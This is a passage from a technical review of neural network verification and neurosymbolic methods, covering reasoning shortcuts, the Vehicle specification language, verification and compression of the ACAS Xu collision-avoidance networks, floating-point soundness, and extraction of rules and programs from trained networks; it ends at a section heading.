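*Ensembles* reveal shortcuts without removing them. The bears method trains five to ten extractors and rewards them for finding different groundings that all give correct answers. Suppose a frame contains only a pedestrian, and half the extractors detect a pedestrian while the other half detect a red light. Both concepts lead to "stop", so the ensemble's average is confident about the action but uncertain about the concept. The extractors agree on green lights, so the average stays confident about those. People can use this uncertainty to choose which concepts to label next, which removes shortcuts with less work than using a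 single network's uncertainty.

A single standard network cannot express this doubt because it gives each concept an independent probability. If it assigns 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "red light", it also assigns 0.25 to "neither". The probability of "stop" drops to 0.75, so training pushes the network back towards false confidence. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses one diffusion model that can represent dependencies between concepts. Its probabilities are at least as reliable as those from bears.

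All these remedies assume that the rules are fixed and correct. If the system also learns its rules from data, many more shortcuts become possible, and a system trained with concept labels may learn accurate concepts but a wrong rule.

### Labels from foundation models

Foundation models, trained on very large collections of text and images, could supply concept labels cheaply. To match millions of pictures to their captions, a model probably has to separate common concepts such as colours and shapes. Marconato and colleagues expect this training to have much the same effect as combining concept labels with multi-task training.

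Labels from foundation models can still be wrong. In November 2025, *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* described a test in which Qwen3-VL had to find what distinguished two sets of pictures. It proposed a complicated rule and missed the actual difference, which was roundness. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but even a model that recognises images well may use symbols that don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues report a finding from *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) that language models, when asked to invent both the concepts and the program for a task, sometimes produce poorly grounded symbols that still lead to correct answers. These "symbol hallucinations" resemble reasoning shortcuts, but the existing theory assumes fixed rules, so it doesn't cover them. An engineer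 who uses a foundation model to label pedestrians therefore still needs a sample labelled by people, with enough rare cases to reveal a systematic confusion.

### From metres to network inputs

When the input is a measurement rather than an image, an engineer usually writes a formula that links the symbol to the world. The embedding gap in this case is between a requirement that gives distances and speeds in physical units such as metres and a verifier that receives numbers scaled for the network.

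Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, illustrate this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures its distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change v in sideways speed. The car provably stays on the road if the wind never changes by more than 1 metre per time step and the network satisfies

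−1.25 < v + 2x − y < 1.25 whenever x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25.

The program converts each reading to a network input with the formula (x + 4) / 8. A reading of −3.25 becomes 0.09375 and a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. Let a and b be the converted readings, so that x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4. Then 2x − y = 16a − 8b − 4, and the verifier has to prove

2.75 < v + 16a − 8b < 5.25 whenever a and b are between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

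The word "metres" doesn't appear in this line, so an error in it is hard to see. An engineer writing it by hand might believe that the sensor covers 8 metres on each side, when it covers only 4, and use (x + 8) / 16.

| Reading in metres | Actual network input | Input under the mistaken formula |
|---|---|---|
| −3.25 | 0.09375 | 0.296875 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.25 | 0.90625 | 0.703125 |

The mistaken condition is 6.75 < v + 32a − 16b < 9.25 for inputs between 0.296875 and 0.703125. The verifier may well prove it, and the proof will be valid. But the running program still uses the original formula, under which the proven statement means

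−1.25 < v + 4x − 2y < 1.25 whenever x and y are between −1.625 and 1.625.

The proof covers only half the required distance from the centre line, and it certifies a network that steers twice as hard as it should. A controller that always returns −4x + 2y satisfies the proven condition exactly. Suppose the car is at rest on the centre line when a steady wind starts pushing it sideways by 0.5 metres per step. With perfect sensor readings, its position over the next four steps is 0.5, −1, 2.5 and −6 metres, so on the fourth step it is past the edge of the road, which is 3 metres from the centre line. A controller that returns −2x + y, the intended output under the real requirement, brings the car back to the centre line after two steps.

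If the training loss contains the same mistake, the network learns to oversteer and the verifier confirms that it does. If different people write the requirement separately for training, verification and the proof about the whole car, the versions may differ without anyone noticing. In the Vehicle language, the engineer writes the requirement once, in metres, together with the conversion formula. A compiler then produces the training loss, the queries for the verifier Marabou and a statement for the proof assistant Agda. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof that the car stays on the road in Agda. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle also records a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

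Daggitt and colleagues proved that the compiler translates correctly into the loss and the verifier's queries, but they did not prove this for Agda. Vehicle accepts only conditions that Marabou can handle, which excludes products of two unknown quantities, and it treats the network's arithmetic as exact. It also relies on the specification using the same conversion formula as the car's software. If the engineer types (x + 8) / 16 into the Vehicle file, the compiler will produce the same wrong query, so someone still has to compare the two formulas or, better, have both programs read the formula from a single file.

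## Replacing a rule table with a network: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

The rules for aircraft collision avoidance can fill a table of more than two gigabytes, whereas the rule for the car in a crosswind fits on one line. Engineers have tried to replace one such table, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, with neural networks. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. The networks became a standard test case for verifiers, so researchers have examined this translation in several ways.

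### From a decision process to a table

The designers wanted to prevent collisions without too many disruptive alerts, and expressed this goal as a Markov decision process. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table derived from it. Each state has seven parts: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from later outcomes to earlier decisions, gives each advisory a score in each state. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

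The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states in regions where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but this left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers cannot hold that much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues considered anything under 120 MB small enough.

Storing only the best advisory for each state would take about 120 MB at one byte per state, but the system also needs the scores. Because its sensors are inexact, it averages the scores of several possible states, and when there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each.

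### Training the networks

A network trained to minimise the squared error in the scores reproduced them accurately but often changed the decision, because the two best advisories in a state can have nearly equal scores. It kept only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. This increased the share to between 90 and 94 per cent. The network's advisory differed from the table's in only 2.02 per cent of all states. This rate is lower than the rate for turns alone because the table gives no turn advisory in most states.

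This network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The system has one second per advisory and may have to handle 30 intruders. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. They trained a small network on each part. Only one of these networks runs for any given state, so this design was slightly faster than the table.

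The table and the networks were compared in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. A near collision here means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without vertical separation. A reversal is a change in the direction of the advised turn, and a split alert is one that the system interrupts with "clear of conflict" before the danger has passed.

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Reversals | Split alerts |
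|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.564 | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| After also accounting for later score adjustments | 1.451 | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first 45 networks caused about a quarter more near collisions than the table. One reason was that the designers had penalised "clear of conflict" if the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, which created a sudden drop in the table's scores. Small networks reproduce such sudden changes poorly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to apply it to the networks' outputs.

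The other problem came from the surrounding program, which adjusts the scores before it chooses an advisory. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores for weaker advisories so that the turn doesn't end too early. The networks had copied the table's decisions, but the modified loss had widened the gap between the best score and the next, so these adjustments changed the networks' decisions less often than the table's. Julian and colleagues corrected this by applying the adjustments before determining which advisory the networks should rank first.

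In the final comparison, the networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, but the difference could be due to chance. The two systems also made different decisions in some encounters. In one simulation, the networks avoided a near collision by issuing an alert seven seconds earlier than the table, and in another they avoided one by advising a turn in the opposite direction from the table's. Julian and colleagues attribute such improvements to the networks' smoother interpolation between the table's states.

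### Ten properties of single outputs

Simulations cover only some of the possible states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a verifier of the same name to check ten input-output properties of the 45 networks. In these networks the best advisory has the lowest score, whereas in Julian and colleagues' description it has the highest. A property copied from one to the other without changing the sign would therefore mean the opposite.

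In words, property 3 says that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Formally:

```
if    1500 <= distance <= 1800         (feet)
and   -0.06 <= direction <= 0.06       (radians)
and   heading >= 3.10                  (radians)
and   own speed >= 980                 (feet per second)
and   intruder speed >= 960            (feet per second)
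then  the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest
```

Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked. The formula covers fewer cases than the English sentence. Headings run from −π to π radians, so 3.10 or more means between about 178 and 180 degrees. An intruder with a heading of −179 degrees is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the formula doesn't cover it.

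Six of the ten properties, including this one, held for every network tested. Property 1 held for 41 of 45 networks. The verifier timed out on the other four, and also on property 7. The remaining two properties failed, for different reasons.

Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Of 36 networks, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is distant, so the specification had been too strict. Property 8 required that an aircraft with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left" receive either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input for which the network gave a different advisory and disagreed with the table. This was a translation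 error, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Even if all ten properties held, aircraft could still collide. At the speeds in property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other within a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The property correctly requires a turn, but if both aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory given that late can keep them 500 feet apart. A proof that the aircraft stay apart has to cover the whole encounter, including how they move after each advisory and which advisory comes next.

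### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range. Sensor noise or a slow pilot therefore cannot explain a failure under these conditions.

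Bak and Tran rounded each state before giving it to a network, which leaves a finite number of inputs that a computer can run. Analysing the networks' weights for every possible encounter would take too much computation. At first they rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. They then partitioned all near collisions by relative position (four squares), the aircraft's own speed (11 ranges), the intruder's speed (12 ranges), heading (240 ranges), previous advisory (five) and whether the vertical separation is changing (two cases). This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

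For each partition, the search works backwards:

1. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory then in force.
2. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have issued that advisory.
3. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, the rounded system cannot reach that group of collisions. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are out of range of each other, it has found a path from a normal start to a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding. They search again with finer rounding if the aircraft stay apart in the replay.

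The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too. In one encounter, the unmanned aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second when an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. The system advises no turn for seven seconds. Then, with the intruder still 54,540 feet away, it advises a weak right turn for 47 seconds, followed by a mixture of strong and weak right turns. The aircraft turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the distance between them falls to 254 feet.

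An average collision rate can hide such cases. For example, the rate falls if a system prevents a hundred collisions and causes ten new ones.

Bak and Tran also tested how often random simulation would find a failure under the same ideal assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at constant altitude and another 100 with changing vertical separation. At constant altitude, each batch had 17.07 failures on average. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no failures. In every constant-altitude failure the simulations found, the intruder flew at 927 feet per second or more, whereas the backward search found a failure with the intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

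Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used finer rounding, they proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs, so an operator relying on it would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft's software. The original networks also failed in an encounter at 964 feet per second, just below that speed range.

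### Whether the table or the translation is at fault

Bak and Tran do not report testing the original table on these encounters, so their results show that the networks are unsafe, but not how much of the failure comes from replacing the table. The table may have given the same advisories, in which case the networks preserved a defect in the original rules.

Some of the encounters suggest why the system failed. In one, it advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. The limit probably comes from the table, since the networks learned from it. In the encounter with the slower intruder, the advisory switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but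 are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network can treat them as very different. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause. If they are right, the fault lies in how the translation encoded the angle, since a correctly computed table should have the same scores at both ends.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. The networks are public, but *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that the developers told Jia and Rinard they could not release the training data for regulatory reasons. Anyone who has the table could replay the encounters using it. If the table keeps the aircraft apart where the networks don't, the translation is at fault. If both fail, retraining the networks to match the table more closely won't help.

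### Keeping the entries that the network gets wrong

A Safety Net corrects the differences between a network and its table without requiring a better network. Engineers compare the two and list the states where they differ, along with the table's answer for each. During flight, the program looks for the current state in this list and uses the network only if the state isn't there.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, describes an earlier version from 2021, whose developers divided the inputs into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no vertical separation. For each box, verifiers tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. If they couldn't, the table's entries for that box went into the list of exceptions.

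The 2026 study applies a simpler check to two open-source systems that resemble early prototypes of the ACAS X family. HCAS advises horizontal turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues ran each network at every grid point (every state listed in the table) and stored the points where it chose the wrong advisory. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and VCAS has nine with about 4 million each.

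| | 2021 version, two designs | HCAS, 2026 | VCAS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before correction | 95.4% and 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 122 MB and 218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exceptions | 162 kB and 39 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Agreement after correction | over continuous regions | at grid points | at grid points |

A network that matches the table at the grid points may still be wrong between them. In the HCAS table, neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart. A network could be right at 0 and 9 degrees but wrong at 4, and a test of the grid points would not detect the error. The box method would, because its proof covers every direction between them. Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding each state to the nearest grid point before consulting either the exceptions or the network, so the network only receives inputs they have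 checked. But rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 20,000 feet moves its apparent position by almost 1,600 feet. The original systems interpolate between grid points instead, so the corrected system can still give a different advisory.

The complete Safety Nets built by Christensen and colleagues take 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS. Both are well below the 4 GiB they give for a table-based ACAS X, but HCAS and VCAS also have much smaller tables. The Safety Nets reproduce only the best advisory, not the scores. A plain list with one byte per grid point would store the same advisories in less space, about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. They also warn that these sizes don't predict those of a production system, since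 HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds and the full ACAS Xu specification has far more states. A production system would also need the scores to handle uncertain measurements and several intruders.

Giving up the scores made the networks easier to train. HCAS's remaining errors may partly come from the jump between −180 and 180 degrees, which represent the same direction. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which have the same values at −180 and 180 degrees.

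A Safety Net guarantees agreement with the table, so it also reproduces any advisory in the table that leads to a collision. Someone still has to check whole encounters. The rounding makes this easier because Bak and Tran's backward search works on any system with a manageable number of rounded inputs.

When a smaller network replaces a larger one, engineers can bound the difference between their outputs over a continuous region of inputs. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) joins the two networks into one that outputs this difference, then calculates how large it can become. If no score differs by more than ε between the networks, the best advisory stays the same wherever it leads the next by more than 2ε. Where the scores are closer, the bound doesn't determine which advisory the smaller network will choose.

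### From real numbers to floating-point code

A verified network and its floating-point code can give different outputs, partly because the order of operations affects rounding. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because that format cannot represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it down to 16,777,216. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. A different processor or software library may add a network's terms in a different order, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

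Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's result. They used image classifiers, not collision-avoidance networks. For each of 64 images, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just confirm that no small change would alter the classification. They then searched for a small change that did alter it when the network ran on ordinary software. They tested each image with five ways of performing the network's calculations and found failures in 82 of the 320 cases. The most error-prone method, a fast algorithm for graphics processors, failed for 25 of the 32 images in one collection. Ordinary inputs should fail much less often, because these images were adjusted to the very edge of what the verifier would accept.

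Proving a property with a small safety margin may not solve the problem, because an attacker who designs the network can make it magnify rounding errors. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as its precision or order of operations, and behave differently on a chosen system. All the verifiers they tested missed this, including ones that control their own rounding errors, because those verifiers bound the exact mathematical result and not what the deployed program computes.

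Reluplex itself uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee correct results. For networks with few inputs, Jia and Rinard proposed in 2021 to round the inputs and run the network on all of them, using the same program that will run in the aircraft. They tested this on networks they had trained themselves. Running all 860,672 rounded inputs took less than a second, and the check included any rounding error in the program. A Safety Net needs the same precaution, because if engineers list its exceptions using a workstation and the aircraft's computer adds numbers in a different order, two nearly equal scores could swap order at a grid point that isn't on the list.

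## Extracting rules or programs that describe a trained network

Engineers could compare the collision-avoidance networks with a table. Most trained networks have no such reference, so anyone who wants to know what rule a network follows has to derive it from the network itself. The result, called a surrogate, is a rule list, decision tree or program that imitates the network. Surrogates usually only describe the network, but some later replace it. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations, 79 of which extract symbolic descriptions from trained networks.

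An extracted rule is sound if it is true of the network on every input. Stan and colleagues repeat the field's old principle that a description of a large network should at least aim to be sound, even if it may never be complete.

### Reading the weights or imitating the behaviour

Some extraction methods use a network's weights and activations. Others treat it as a black box, run it on many inputs and fit a simpler model to its outputs.

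KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and colleagues developed around 1990, belongs to the first family. It turns a set of rules into a network's starting weights, trains the network on examples and then extracts revised rules from the trained weights. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, belongs to the second. It grows a decision tree from the network's outputs. Where a branch contains too few real examples, it generates artificial ones and runs those through the network too.

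A single neuron can show how weight reading works. Suppose an engineer inserts the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian (P) or a red light (R)" into a neuron. The neuron also receives two inputs that the rule doesn't mention, a wet road (W) and a car close behind (C). It outputs "stop" if the weighted total is above zero. The engineer then trains it on recordings of human drivers.

| | P | R | W | C | Bias |
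|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rule | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| After training | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −3.2 |

The extraction looks for the smallest sets of conditions that keep the total above zero whatever the other inputs are. If there is a pedestrian, the worst case is a dry road with no red light and a car close behind, which gives 4.3 − 1.0 − 3.2 = 0.1. The car still stops, so "if there is a pedestrian, stop" is sound. For a red light the worst case gives 3.9 − 1.0 − 3.2 = −0.3, so the red light alone isn't enough. Adding a wet road raises the worst case to 0.8, and adding "no car close behind" raises it to 0.7. Without a pedestrian or a red light, the total never exceeds −2.1. The exact rule is therefore

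S ↔ P ∨ (R ∧ (W ∨ ¬C)).

The neuron has learned to run red lights on dry roads when another car is close behind.

This search becomes slow with many inputs, because each one doubles the number of combinations. In a deep network, the rules for most neurons also refer to other neurons that have no names. Faster methods take shortcuts, such as ignoring small weights, which here would give "pedestrian or red light". That rule matches the neuron on 15 of the 16 combinations. A decision tree would probably give the same rule if its examples contained few cars running red lights. The engineer would then conclude that the inserted rule had survived training.

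### What fidelity hides

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the network agree. Suppose the one combination on which they differ occurs in one frame out of a thousand. The surrogate "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light" then has a fidelity of 99.9 per cent. The surrogate never breaks the driving rule, but the network breaks it in each of those frames, which at ten frames per second is about 36 frames per hour of driving.

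High fidelity does provide a limit on violations. Suppose the surrogate always obeys a constraint and disagrees with the network on a share ε of inputs. Wherever the network breaks the constraint, the surrogate obeys it, so their outputs must differ. Every violation is therefore also a disagreement, and

share of inputs on which the network breaks the constraint ≤ ε.

In the driving example both sides equal 0.1 per cent, so no tighter bound is possible without further information. The bound applies only to the distribution used to define ε. In heavy city traffic, the same combination might occur in one frame in fifty, and the network would then break the rule in 2 per cent of frames. Engineers also have to estimate ε from a sample. If they find no disagreement in 3,000 independently drawn frames, they can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 0.1 per cent.

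It helps to measure fidelity separately on the inputs the constraint concerns. If frames with a red light and no pedestrian make up 2 per cent of the total, the surrogate's output differs from the network's in 5 per cent of them. The overall fidelity of 99.9 per cent comes mostly from frames in which any sensible rule would give the same answer.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) raises a different objection, that fidelity compares a surrogate with the network rather than with the world. In one example, Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions and another directly to the data. He measured agreement by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

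| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with the network's predictions (fidelity) | 0.92 |
| Network with the actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data, with the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with the actual costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitates the network well but predicts costs less accurately than an ordinary linear model. It loses the non-linear patterns that made the network better and reproduces some of the network's mistakes. In a second test, on Californian house prices, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle of the income range and in the top tenth. It predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle but more accurately at the top, so fidelity did not indicate which model to trust.

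How much this matters depends on the purpose of the extraction. High fidelity is not a reason to rely on a surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs. But checking whether a network obeys a constraint requires a description of the network, including its mistakes. The surrogate's weakness for that purpose is that it misses the remaining 8 per cent of the variation, which may contain the violations.

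### Proving an extracted rule

An engineer who wants more than measured agreement between an extracted rule and the network can check the rule with a verifier. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard this is for rules of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ". For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative totals with zero, checking such a rule is co-NP-complete, like the search for a second grounding. This holds even if each condition only sets a range for a single input or output. Extraction therefore supplies statements worth verifying but doesn't avoid the difficulty of verifying them.

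Wurm also considers sets of rules. A set is consistent if some network satisfies all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. For example, "the output is 0 whenever the input is 0 or less" is not exhaustive, because it does not determine the output for positive inputs. Adding "the output is 1 whenever the input is between −1 and 1" makes the set inconsistent, since an input of 0 would need two outputs. Deciding whether a set is consistent or exhaustive is co-NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as checking a single rule.

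He then proves that a finite set of such rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network's output never changes. If the output does change, there is a small box of inputs in which it varies steadily and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the outputs around slightly inside this box produces a different network that still satisfies every rule, so the rules don't determine the output. However, the proof requires outputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to a final decision such as "stop" or "go". The formula extracted from the driving neuron describes that decision completely, but doesn't give the total on which the decision is based.

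Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that extracts rules and tries to prove them. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on a collection of images, and record its answers and the values of the neurons in one layer.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from those values. Each path that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 3 is on and neuron 12 is off, the answer is 2".
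3. Take the rule that covers the most images, and find the lowest and highest value of every pixel and neuron across those images.
4. For each of the other nine digits, ask the verifier Marabou whether any input within these ranges gets a higher score for that digit.

If step 4 fails, Prophecy narrows the ranges. It first fixes the neurons at their values for a single image, then fixes the pixels too. The last attempt always succeeds, but it proves only that the network gives the right answer for that image. Anyone relying on a Prophecy proof has to check which ranges it covers.

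Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covered 4,332 training images and was right on every test image it applied to. However, it nearly restates that 5 has the highest score. It uses a layer of ten neurons, apparently one for each digit's final score, and requires the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and those for eight other digits to be at or below 1,778.3, so only 9 could still score higher than 5. A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer with 32 neurons, is more informative about how the network works but was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had excluded six of the other digits and run out of time on three.

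Gopinath and colleagues also looked for rules that predict when CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, confuses cars and trucks. The decision tree had 263,168 activations to choose from and only a few hundred training images. Its main rule for correct answers was right on all the training images it covered, but on only 67 per cent of the test images it covered. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, so the rule did no better than predicting that CLIP is always right. With so many activations, a few can easily separate a small set of images by chance.

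A rule about neurons can make a proof easier even when those neurons have no obvious meaning. To prove "if A, then B" for a whole network, an engineer can look for a pattern in a middle layer, prove that A always produces the pattern, and then prove that the pattern always leads to B. Each proof covers only part of the network. Gopinath and colleagues suggest this for networks such as the ACAS Xu networks.

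### Decompiling transformers into programs

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read a sequence of symbols called tokens. Their attention heads let each position collect information from itself and earlier positions, and small networks called MLPs then process each position separately. RASP is a family of programming languages whose instructions mirror these operations. Researchers could already compile RASP programs into transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, extracting RASP programs from small transformers trained in the normal way.

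The first step translates a transformer into a program. This translation is proven to be exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the activations by an amount that depends on the input, without changing the network's output. The translation creates a separate variable for each route that information about a token or its position can take through the attention heads, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

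The second step, pruning, replaces parts of the program with constants and keeps the changes that hardly affect the output. Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the network at every relevant position. Finally, they simplify the remaining program by replacing tables of numbers with named operations where possible, such as "select the position where these two tokens are equal".

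For the most frequent symbol, both networks shrank to three lines. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, the program is essentially:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line calculates what share of the string each symbol makes up. The second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, so the most frequent symbol gets the highest probability. Another program copies a list in which no number repeats. It records which number precedes each position, then finds the position preceded by the number it has just written and copies the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and it has just written 23, it writes 6.

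Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the table gives the results for the network that performed best on longer inputs.

| Tasks | Network works on longer inputs | Short program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and copying without repeats | yes | yes |
| Copying with repeats, parity, binary addition | no | no |
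| Nine formal languages, including brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep | yes | yes |
| Five formal languages, including brackets nested up to 3 deep | yes | no |
| Three other formal languages | no | no |

The bracket results show that a failed extraction is weak evidence about the network. Extraction failed on the network for depth three because a linear operation could not replace its layer normalisation. That network still made no mistakes at any length, and the networks for depths two, four and twelve used similar short algorithms.

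Huang and colleagues' method couldn't extract programs from networks that fail on longer inputs. They regard this as a finding, since such networks probably don't contain a simple algorithm. Their explanation is plausible, but the method is still limited as a safety check, because engineers have the most reason to inspect networks that behave badly on unfamiliar inputs.

The initial translation is exact if its condition holds, but the pruned program that people can read is an approximation. Even if someone proves that this program obeys a constraint, a network that only just meets the 90 per cent threshold for matching it could still break the constraint on up to 10 per cent of inputs.

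Networks trained on the same task don't always yield the same program. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task, varying only the random seed. On the most-frequent-symbol task, all ten networks gave the same program. On the task of copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring symbols is unique, seven networks could be decompiled, and they gave four different programs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier work showing that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. An extracted program that fits a network is therefore a valid description of it, but other programs may fit the same network.

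### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, updating an internal state at each step. A finite automaton works similarly but has a fixed list of states, so it is a natural form for a surrogate. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) presents a method for extracting one. It uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying whether chosen sequences belong to a language, and takes the answers from the trained network's classifications.

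Suppose a network should accept a log of valve operations only if every "open" is followed by "close" before the next "open". After checking how the network classifies some short logs, L* proposes an automaton with the states "valve open", "valve closed" and "rule broken". The method then searches for a log that the automaton and the network classify differently. To guide the search, it groups the network's internal states into regions, which gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the one from L*. When the two automata classify a log differently, the method runs the network on that log. If the network's result differs from that of the L* automaton, L* revises its automaton. Otherwise, the method divides the regions more finely.

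Suppose this search finds a log with two "open" events separated by thirty other events, and the network accepts it. The automaton has to change, because it should describe what the network does. But the engineer can also compare the log with the written requirement and see that the network is wrong. Weiss and colleagues found real errors this way. One of their networks, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified every example in its training and test sets correctly, yet the extraction quickly found short strings that it got wrong. The counterexamples from an extraction can therefore be useful even if nobody uses the finished automaton. A search that finds no more disagreements doesn't prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

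### Inserting rules, training and extracting them again

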